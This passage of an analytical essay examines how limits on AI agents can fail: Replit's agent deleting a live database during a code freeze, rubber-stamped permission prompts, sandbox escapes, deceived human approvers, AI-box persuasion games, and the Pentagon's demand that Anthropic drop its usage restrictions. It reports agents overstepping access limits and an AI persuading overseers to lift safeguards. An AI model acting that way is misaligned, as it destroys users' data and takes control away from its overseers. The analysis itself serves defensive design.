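Withholding the password to the live database would almost certainly have prevented this deletion. The agent's command would have failed no matter how badly it misunderstood the freeze, and Lemkin would not have needed to give any of his eleven warnings.

But he couldn't have just withheld the password. The agent needed a database to build and test the application, and there was only one, so locking the agent out of the live data would have stopped the work. Somebody had to create a second database first. Professional programmers ordinarily take this precaution, but Replit sold its service to people who were not programmers and might not know to ask for it.

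Replit has now built the separation into its product. According to Replit, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published application connects separately to the live one. The agent can still read a copy of the live data, which is enough to investigate many faults, but Replit does not let it change the live data itself.

The agent can still damage the live database indirectly. When the user publishes a new version of the application, Replit applies any changes in the structure of the development database to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. So if the agent wrongly deletes a table in development and the user doesn't notice, publishing can delete the live table too, even though the password still keeps the agent from changing the live database directly.

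Lemkin's freeze also covered the code, which a missing password would not have protected, because an agent whose job is to edit code needs access to it. He could have revoked that access for the weekend, but then the agent could not have done its job.

### What people do with permission prompts

Making the agent ask before each command could also have protected the database. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, long worked this way by default. Instead of giving the agent standing permission, a person can approve or refuse each command.

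Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe and routine. If only one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

The software blog Hyrax reports that in a test Anthropic ran, testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands they faced, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's safeguard classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as the session went on.

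Users who approve 97% of prompts would refuse about 300 out of 10,000. If ten of the 10,000 were dangerous and users were no better than the testers at spotting them, only one or two of those refusals would stop something dangerous. Nearly all the rest would presumably come from users who wanted the work done differently.

By then approval has become a habit, which offers little protection. The prompt is supposed to bring in someone with information the agent lacks, but if that person clicks "approve" without reading, the agent is in effect approving its own commands. This may be worse than having no prompt, because everyone involved believes that somebody has checked. OpenAI's Spec warns that if an agent asks for confirmation of trivial actions, its user may get used to confirming everything.

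If each reviewer stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes were unrelated, two reviewers would stop about 25%, and it would take about fifteen to match the classifier. Their mistakes would probably overlap, so even more reviewers would be needed.

Asking users fewer, larger questions might work better. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Users may often reject a plan only because they have thought of something better, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

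Anthropic has moved away from the prompts. Since August 2026, "auto mode" has been the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, Claude makes the permission decisions and safeguards check each action before it runs. Enterprise customers still have to choose it. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents run for longer, so independent tests would be welcome, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large. Even so, a classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands has only about a 31% chance of stopping ten out of ten, if its misses are unrelated.

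### Sealing off the agent

A sandbox, an environment sealed off from everything else, also reduces the number of approval prompts, because nobody needs to approve a command that can only affect files inside it. The number of prompts that remain depends on how often the agent's work requires something outside the sandbox.

In a hypothetical session of 200 commands, 180 of which stay inside the project's folder, a sandbox user would see 20 prompts instead of 200. With so few prompts, she would still be in the early part of a session, when the testers were most alert, but even then they missed about five in six dangerous commands. Most of the benefit comes from the 180 commands she no longer sees, because the sandbox limits what they can do whether or not anyone is paying attention.

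Access limits can fail too, and agents have sometimes got past them without human help.

Limits on ability also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, since somebody has to configure each new capability. An agent cannot download a missing component without internet access, or check whether its repair works without the test database. It will then either stop and report failure or produce something untested.

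Constant requests for approval cause a milder version of the same problem. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains, a user who has to approve every file change cannot start a large job and walk away. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes for review. Auto mode may account for only part of that difference, since the customers who adopted it first may already have been more productive.

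People are also tempted to remove tight limits altogether. Claude Code has an option called "dangerously skip permissions", which turns off every prompt. Some programmers use it to avoid answering too many prompts, even though Anthropic considers it unsafe in most situations. A designer who adds another prompt should therefore take into account the users who will respond by turning them all off.

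This is an argument for giving an agent only the access its task requires, which software engineers call least privilege. Replit's agent can read live data but not alter it, which probably covers most of what it needs. The bookkeeper could likewise have a read-only feed from the bank and permission to prepare payments that the owner sends herself. She would then check a few payments a week, with names and amounts she recognises, instead of answering a question about every step of the accounts. If the company later wants the bookkeeper to pay regular suppliers on its own, the administrator can give it a login that can pay only those suppliers. Payments to a new supplier would still have to wait for the owner, which will sometimes be a nuisance.

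## Impersonating or misleading the person in charge

Holding a payment for the owner's approval protects the company only if she knows who wants the payment and what she is approving. In two large thefts, people authorized to approve transfers were wrong about one or the other. Neither theft involved an AI agent, but the people who control an AI's limits can be deceived in the same ways.

### A deceived employee at Arup

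In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The message was about a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee joined a video conference with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues, then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts over a week. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that the firm had lost about HK$200 million (US$26 million) by the time the police heard about the transfers on 29 January.

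The police believe that the fraudsters recorded the meeting in advance, using public video and audio of the officer. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024, says that the employee therefore had no real interaction with the fraudster during the meeting. The fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message, so the fake video had to be convincing for only one meeting.

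The recording could not answer questions, so almost any question might have exposed it. But a police inspector told The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that fraudsters pose as superiors because subordinates tend not to interrupt them. The fraudsters also claim to be busy and leave as soon as they have given their orders.

Arup said the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*. Passwords and bank logins could not have stopped it, because the employee was entitled to use them. Dezeen, a design magazine, reports that the employee discovered the fraud after raising the matter with headquarters. A call to the real financial officer before the first transfer would probably have saved all the money.

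Fraudsters have kept using this method. US prosecutors announced charges against three people over an alleged $129 million fraud that used AI to impersonate executives (US Department of Justice, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). The accused allegedly told employees to contact outside lawyers about the deal and then impersonated the lawyers too, so an employee who tried to check the story would have reached another member of the group. Woollacott adds that one of the accused kept a handwritten script for persuading victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues (*Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, 2026).

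Seniority is not much protection either. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) describes a chief executive who transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after scammers posed as the company's chairman on WhatsApp.

### Three deceived approvers at Bybit

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, required more than one person to approve any transfer of its reserves. On 21 February 2025, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve a routine transfer of ether, a digital currency. Thirty minutes after Zhou signed, the chief financial officer called to tell him that all the ether was gone, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story. The thieves had taken about $1.5 billion, the largest theft in the industry's history. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible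 for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

The executives had approved the transfer through software from a supplier called Safe. According to Bybit, the forensic review found that the attackers had obtained a Safe developer's credentials and used them to get into Safe's systems. The investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. The attackers changed Safe's web page so that it displayed the transfer Bybit intended, but the executives' signatures gave the attackers control of the account.

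The attackers took care not to alarm anyone else. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they worked during the developer's normal hours and stayed undetected until the theft. The altered page targeted particular Bybit accounts, so Safe's other customers had little chance of noticing a fault.

Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* reports that Zhou said all the signers saw the correct address on the page. The evidence supports him, since investigators found the altered code on all three signers' computers, according to Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. Two minutes after the theft, somebody, presumably the attackers, replaced the altered code with a clean version.

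The hardware device that the signers used to approve the transaction also displayed its details. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that they approved it without verifying the full details on the device. Doing so might have prevented the theft, if they could understand what was displayed.

### Why more approvers may not help

The Arup employee was wrong about who was asking, while the Bybit executives were acting on a genuine request but were wrong about what they were signing. A check that would have stopped one theft could therefore have been useless against the other. If someone had called Zhou to ask whether he wanted the transfer, he would have honestly said yes. At Arup, comparing the account numbers with the instructions would have shown no mismatch, because the employee was sending the money where the supposed financial officer wanted it.

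A second approver might have stopped the fraud against Arup, particularly one who had not been at the meeting. The request was probably more convincing because the fraudsters showed several fake colleagues on screen, none of whom objected.

Bybit already had the extra approvers that Arup lacked, but all three relied on the same false page.

A small extension of the earlier model shows how much this matters. Suppose that attackers falsify the shared display in a share c of their attempts, which deceives everyone who relies on it. In the remaining attempts, each of n approvers is deceived with probability b, independently of the others. The chance that all of them approve a bad request is then

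c + (1 − c)bⁿ

If c is 5% and b is 20%, one approver lets through 24% of bad requests, two let through 8.8% and three let through 5.8%. Adding more approvers can't bring the figure below 5%. But two approvers let through 4.8% if one of them uses a separate source of information, which also misleads her 20% of the time. That is slightly less than a hundred approvers looking at the same page would let through.

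With an AI agent, the shared source could easily be the agent itself. Suppose the furniture company requires both the owner and the administrator to approve any change to the bookkeeper's permissions, and both rely on a summary the bookkeeper writes. If the summary describes a new permission to pay strangers as "updated supplier settings", both may approve it. The summary could be wrong because the bookkeeper made a mistake or because a doctored invoice misled it. Extra scrutiny for requests to unlock something doesn't help if nobody can tell that this is one. The payment system should therefore display the actual change in permissions, and at least one approver should read it there.

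### The AI-box games

An AI could also describe the change accurately and argue for it. Bostrom worried that a boxed machine might persuade someone to release it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, had role-played this in 2002. He played the AI, a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it, and they exchanged text messages for at least two hours. Yudkowsky names the first two gatekeepers as Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. Both released him. He would have owed Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had refused.

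Both gatekeepers let him out. Yudkowsky (2002) recalled in a July mailing list post that the second game took about four hours. He then suggested rules for later games. The player acting as the AI may not offer real bribes, and the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so tricking the gatekeeper into it doesn't count.

The games are poor evidence about real safeguards. A short history, *AI-Box Experiment*, counts five games, three won by the AI and two by the gatekeeper. Other people have since played, and Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports further wins and changed rules. The players were volunteers interested in the subject, and a gatekeeper who gave in lost very little. Nobody can examine what persuaded the first two gatekeepers who gave in, because Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that readers could not decide that the same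 arguments would have failed on them.

The rules also remove some of the protections that a real gatekeeper could have. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full two hours, and typing one phrase releases the AI at once. He cannot stop to ask a colleague or wait a day before deciding. The games still suggest that a person who expects to resist may be wrong, which is a reason not to rely on a gatekeeper's confidence. Much larger experiments with real AI systems can now be used to estimate how often AI persuasion works.

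### What experiments on AI persuasion have found

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in Britain. Some participants talked to an AI that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. The conversations averaged about seven minutes. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

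Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 conditions in the first experiment, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's views, but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign.

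Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

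The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from the single open conversation. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ.) On a yes-or-no version of one question, the covert persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics, the subject never came up for 40% of the group. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its effect on the others was about 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect, so passing remarks also seem to be much weaker than a sustained argument.

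### From signing a petition to lifting a safeguard

None of these experiments involved asking an official to lift a safeguard. Signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the actions they studied were relatively undemanding. An administrator who turns on payments may lose her job if it goes badly. She has probably had some training, knows that people may try to mislead her, and can consult someone else. The percentages are therefore probably higher than the success rate of a single request to a careful official.

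In other respects, an official may be easier to persuade than the participants were. The covert chatbot struggled to find a chance to persuade people, but the AI bookkeeper has one whenever an invoice is due and it has to stop, and its principals already have to talk to it as part of their work. In the petition experiments, the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An administrator who already finds the limit a nuisance is in a similar position, since the AI only has to get her to act, not change her mind.

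An attacker, or an AI with a goal of its own, may also need to persuade only one of the people who can lift a limit. If ten administrators can each lift it and each has a 2% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is about 18%, assuming they decide independently. The chance is higher if the AI can ask more than once. So a small effect may matter when one person's agreement is enough, and the experiments give some reason to think the effect is not zero.

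### Does a missing ability resist manipulation?

When the limit is on ability, no forged email or clever argument can give the bookkeeper the missing skill, but whoever deceives the owner can get her to order it restored. The limit protects her because restoring the skill takes time. Someone has to find a specialist, collect training data, pay for the work and test the result, and during that time somebody may notice that the order makes no sense.

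Suppose the deception has the same chance, h, of being exposed each day. The chance that it lasts t days is then (1 − h)ᵗ. If h is 10%, the deception has a 90% chance of lasting one day but only a 12% chance of lasting 20. If h is 2%, it has a 67% chance of lasting 20 days. The delay therefore helps much more in a company where people ask questions than in one where they don't.

The time needed to restore a missing ability helps most against impersonation, because the real person is still around to notice. If a thief orders the restoration in the owner's name, the specialist may call her about the data, or she may see the bill. At Arup, about two weeks passed between the first message and the report to the police. A fraud that required three weeks of technical work might have been discovered before it did any damage, although it may have been the transfers that made the employee uneasy.

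Ringing the real owner to check helps less if she is the one who has been misled. She confirms the order to the specialist, and her confidence may reassure everyone else. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), another British study, found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect of a conversation remained after a month, so an owner who had to confirm her order a month later might well be less convinced. But the bookkeeper can repeat its case every day, so it would be wiser to have her discuss the order with a person who has not been talking to the bookkeeper.

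A delay alone would probably not have saved Bybit, whose executives discovered the fraud because the money was gone. If they had waited a week and then checked the same false page, they would presumably have signed the transaction again. The attackers would have had to keep the page up longer, giving Safe more time to find it, but they had already avoided detection there once.

Involving more people may not help either. Five specialists who all work from one forged order can all be deceived by it, as Bybit's three signers were all deceived together. They may also assume that checking the order is someone else's job, and a contractor has a financial reason not to ask whether the client really wants the work. A fraudster can tell everyone that the project is confidential, as the fraudster in the Arup case did about the transaction. The script in the $129 million case was designed to keep victims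 from having the conversations that this defence relies on.

The argument also fails when the missing ability is quick to restore. If a specialist can restore the payment skill in an afternoon, or the clerk can paste in a help page, the work is finished before anyone has time to question it.

The thief may not need the AI. Arup's employee could already make transfers, and so can the furniture company's owner. Anyone who can convince her to spend three weeks restoring the bookkeeper's ability to make payments can probably convince her to spend five minutes paying a false invoice herself. Removing an ability from an AI protects best against things the deceived person could not do without the AI.

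If retraining is slow, a missing ability has one advantage over a waiting period. Both give people time to check, but the owner can cancel a waiting period she set herself, and a caller with a convincing emergency will ask her to. She cannot get the retraining finished by five o'clock just by ordering it, though more money may speed it up. To use that time, the company could have the specialist report any retraining order to its outside accountant before starting work, on a number that neither the owner nor the bookkeeper supplied.

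## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its usage restrictions

A powerful customer can try to get a limit lifted without deception, by openly demanding the change and threatening the supplier if it refuses. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did this to Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic kept the limit, the department excluded Claude from its supply chain, and two federal courts have since disagreed about much of what happened.

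### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) describes Claude as deeply embedded in classified work, including intelligence analysis and operational planning.

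Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy that prohibits certain uses of Claude. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human making each decision. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

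In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause letting the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which presumably left Michael little room to compromise.

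According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department could call them in real time and ask for an exception to one of the restrictions. This resembles Halac and Yared's cap with an escape clause. But officers in the middle of an operation would have had to wait for the company to answer and agree. Michael later cited the offer as evidence that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military decisions. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations apart from its usage policy.

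### Three days to agree

Michael had already become suspicious when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

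Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. He would also stop other agencies and the department's partners from working with Anthropic.

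Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He said he could declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

One threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, and the other that it was too important to do without. Lin took this as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. Both could be true, because a supplier's refusal is most dangerous to a customer who depends on it. But on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formalized the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which makes the threats look more like bargaining.

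Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for that order. In early March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove the company's products.

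### A limit that depended on the customer

The restrictions were especially weak permission limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the department used the model. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The company also could not alter a model or shut it down once the department had installed it.

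If an officer had used Claude to track large numbers of Americans, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it. So if the Pentagon had meant to break the contract, it could have done so without asking for a new one. It may have wanted the clause removed because it expected to comply with it, or expected its contractors to. A software firm that builds a targeting system on Claude has its own lawyers, who may refuse to breach a supplier's terms even if a general wants them to. A contractual limit may therefore do very little to restrain a dishonest customer, even if it works quite well on a law-abiding one.

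A limit inside the product works differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Lin's order does not describe them, but they may well have been questions about dangerous diseases, some of which a CDC scientist and someone planning an attack might both ask. The staff had good reasons for asking but could not lift the limit themselves. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to let the agency use the model for its work, and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

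The commercial safeguards worked without the customer's cooperation, but they also blocked legitimate users. The military contract clause did not block anyone by accident, but it could not have stopped anyone who ignored it. Both limited permission rather than ability, since Anthropic could open up the CDC's access without first training Claude in microbiology.

### Two rulings on two laws

Hegseth had made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

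| Issue | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Covert or malicious acts | Any manipulation that denies a function, whatever the motive |
| Urgency | The government showed none | Enough to justify giving notice afterwards |
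| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Under the 2018 law, a supply-chain risk is a risk that somebody will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that the other words in that list give "manipulate" a hostile sense. The majority disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange or control something skilfully, and "deny" to mean decline to allow it. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

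Henderson thought that words such as "sabotage" referred to deliberate subversion through deception. She thought Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares her worry that ordinary licence terms could now count as a security threat.

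The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the designation under one law can be unlawful while the designation under the other stands. They do conflict over Hegseth's motive. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Michael's memo justifying the designation also complained of the company's hostility in the press. Hegseth's demand on 24 February supports the majority, because he told Anthropic to accept a contract term, not to stay silent. But newspapers were already covering the dispute by then, so the order of events doesn't settle what his motive was.

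On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

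### Why the next version matters

The government at first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Its lawyers later stopped defending this claim because the company had no means of disabling the model. A model stays as it is once the department has installed it. Anthropic cannot update it the way a phone company updates a phone, and has to train a new model to replace it.

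Anthropic could therefore neither lift nor tighten any limit in the copy the department already had. The D.C. Circuit majority also considered later versions, which the department would need because, in the opinion's words, it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version. If it had signed the "all lawful uses" clause and then trained the next Claude to refuse any task that looked like domestic surveillance, the contract would have permitted lawful tasks of that kind, but the model would still have refused them.

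Lin had considered the same risk and found it manageable. The department and its cloud providers test every new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real use, and the department decides when to install it. If a new version refused to do something important, the testers could reject it and keep the old one.

This seems a good answer to an open refusal, which a tester would notice as soon as she asked the model to do the task. It is a weaker answer to a change that appears only in rare circumstances. However, the government had no evidence that Anthropic planned such a change, and Lin observed that many other suppliers of military software could try the same thing. The majority has the better argument about time. A customer can keep last year's model for a while, but the right to reject new versions may not be much use if its opponents have this year's model.

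Under the majority's reading, a contract clause can amount to manipulating a product. If so, training the product to refuse, or removing the skill altogether, would seem to fit the definition even better, because either one changes what the product itself does. Making a limit harder to lift may therefore give the government a stronger legal reason to exclude the supplier.

### Urgency and war

After months of talks, Hegseth set a three-day deadline. QOSHE's *Can the Military Prevent AI From Going Full Terminator?* (2026) reports that the United States attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the deadline expired. Preparations for the war may have contributed to the short deadline, but the government might equally have wanted to end an embarrassing argument.

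The department said the matter could not wait, so it skipped the formal advance notice and gave Anthropic no chance to respond before the designation took effect. Hegseth had, however, threatened the designation in person on 24 February. Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March, after it had sued.

On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. MeriTalk quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against a court managing how the department obtained vital technology "during an active military conflict". The war therefore counted in the government's favour months before the same judges decided whether the designation was legal.

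Lin took a different view in August. The government had shown no particular need for speed, and it controlled when any future model went into service. Five months after she suspended the other designation in March, the government could not point to any resulting harm. White House officials had also discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model in April, which suggests they did not think the company was a saboteur.

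In September the D.C. Circuit majority held that the need to move quickly justified hearing from Anthropic after the fact. The judges wrote that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than accept the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. They also found that the lack of earlier notice had not harmed Anthropic, since Hegseth had considered and rejected its objections by June.

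The 180-day removal period doesn't fit well with the department's claim of urgency. If the department had believed that Anthropic might sabotage it in wartime, it would hardly have planned to keep Claude for up to six months. It could reply that replacing software in classified systems takes time, so the work has to start early. That is a fair reason to start in March, but it doesn't explain why the department couldn't give Anthropic a week or two to correct the claim that the company could switch Claude off, which turned out to be wrong.

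### Elected authority and the supplier's judgement

The government's best argument is that elected officials, rather than a private company, should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters choose the president, Congress passes the laws that govern the military, and courts enforce those laws. The public cannot elect or remove Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If every supplier has its own list of forbidden missions, commanders have to plan around all of the lists, and some may reflect opinions that few voters share.

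Thayer (2026) makes a more measured version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential AI keeps control over lawful uses of it. This argument would hold even if Anthropic were right about autonomous weapons, because a company with much worse judgement could claim the same power.

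Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions. He first argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a belief Anthropic based on training and testing the model, and that a mistake could kill the wrong people. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) similarly argues that such weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants and would miss subtle signs of what people intend to do. Human Rights Watch is not neutral, since it campaigns for a treaty against these weapons, but two of the judges who ruled for the government had similar doubts about the technology. At the May hearing, Katsas remarked that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant this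 as a reason for the department to be wary of Claude, but it is also a reason not to let Claude choose whom to kill.

Amodei's second argument concerned rights. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, his public refusal of 26 February, he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but not for mass surveillance at home. Anthropic had told the department that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully hold millions of records about people that nobody has time to read, but an AI could read them all and write a profile of each person.

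"Any lawful use" is also a permission limit, and others can lift it. Congress can widen it by passing a law and the courts by interpreting one, but the department's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is lawful. If they adopt a broader reading of the law, Claude's permitted uses grow without a change to the contract.

The reliability argument seems a sound reason for a supplier to refuse to sell a product for a particular purpose, whoever is in office, because the supplier has seen how the product fails. The department could still test Claude itself and disagree. The surveillance argument seems better addressed to Congress, because a contract with one company protects Americans only from surveillance that uses that company's model. The government's argument that elected officials should have control is a good reason to let the department buy from another company, but a less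 obvious reason to label Anthropic a security risk for refusing.

### Compulsion and replacement

Hegseth could set a three-day deadline because Anthropic only had to sign to agree. That made the company easier to coerce than Schelling's shop assistant, who could not open the safe. An order under the Defense Production Act, if legal, could have removed the restrictions almost as fast. The department already had the model, so neither side would have needed to build anything more once the restrictions were gone.

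If Claude had lacked the necessary skills, the same order would have required Anthropic's engineers to gather data and train a new model, which would have taken far longer than three days. It would also have raised the question of whether a government can force a company to create something, which Apple and the FBI had fought over in a case about a locked iPhone. An order to withhold a model is much easier to obey. In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users (Hale, *'Way out of line'*, 2026).

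A capability limit would probably have withstood compulsion better, but it is hard to see how Anthropic could have built one. Spying on Americans takes the same skills as analysing foreign intelligence, which the policy allowed, and differs mainly in whose messages the model reads. A model that can help plan an operation can probably also help choose targets. Removing those skills would have removed much of what the department was paying for.

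Unreliability does not work as a capability limit either. Claude may be bad at running an autonomous weapon, but somebody can still connect it to one and tell it to try. An access limit, such as keeping Claude away from weapon controls and databases about Americans, would suit the two restrictions better. But the department runs those systems, so it would decide when to connect Claude to them.

Lin's ruling, the more favourable of the two for Anthropic, left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, so even complete victory in court would not have kept the restrictions in force. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and Treasury staff had lost access by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's own systems were harder to change, which is why the order allowed 180 days for the switch. If retraining Claude to restore a missing skill had taken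 a year, the Pentagon would have switched suppliers instead. A limit that takes longer to lift than the customer needs to switch suppliers therefore adds no further protection.

Much of the cost of switching suppliers falls on the supplier that kept its limit. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about dealing with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Other AI companies, several of which had already loosened their policies on military work, could see that they might lose business too if they refused.

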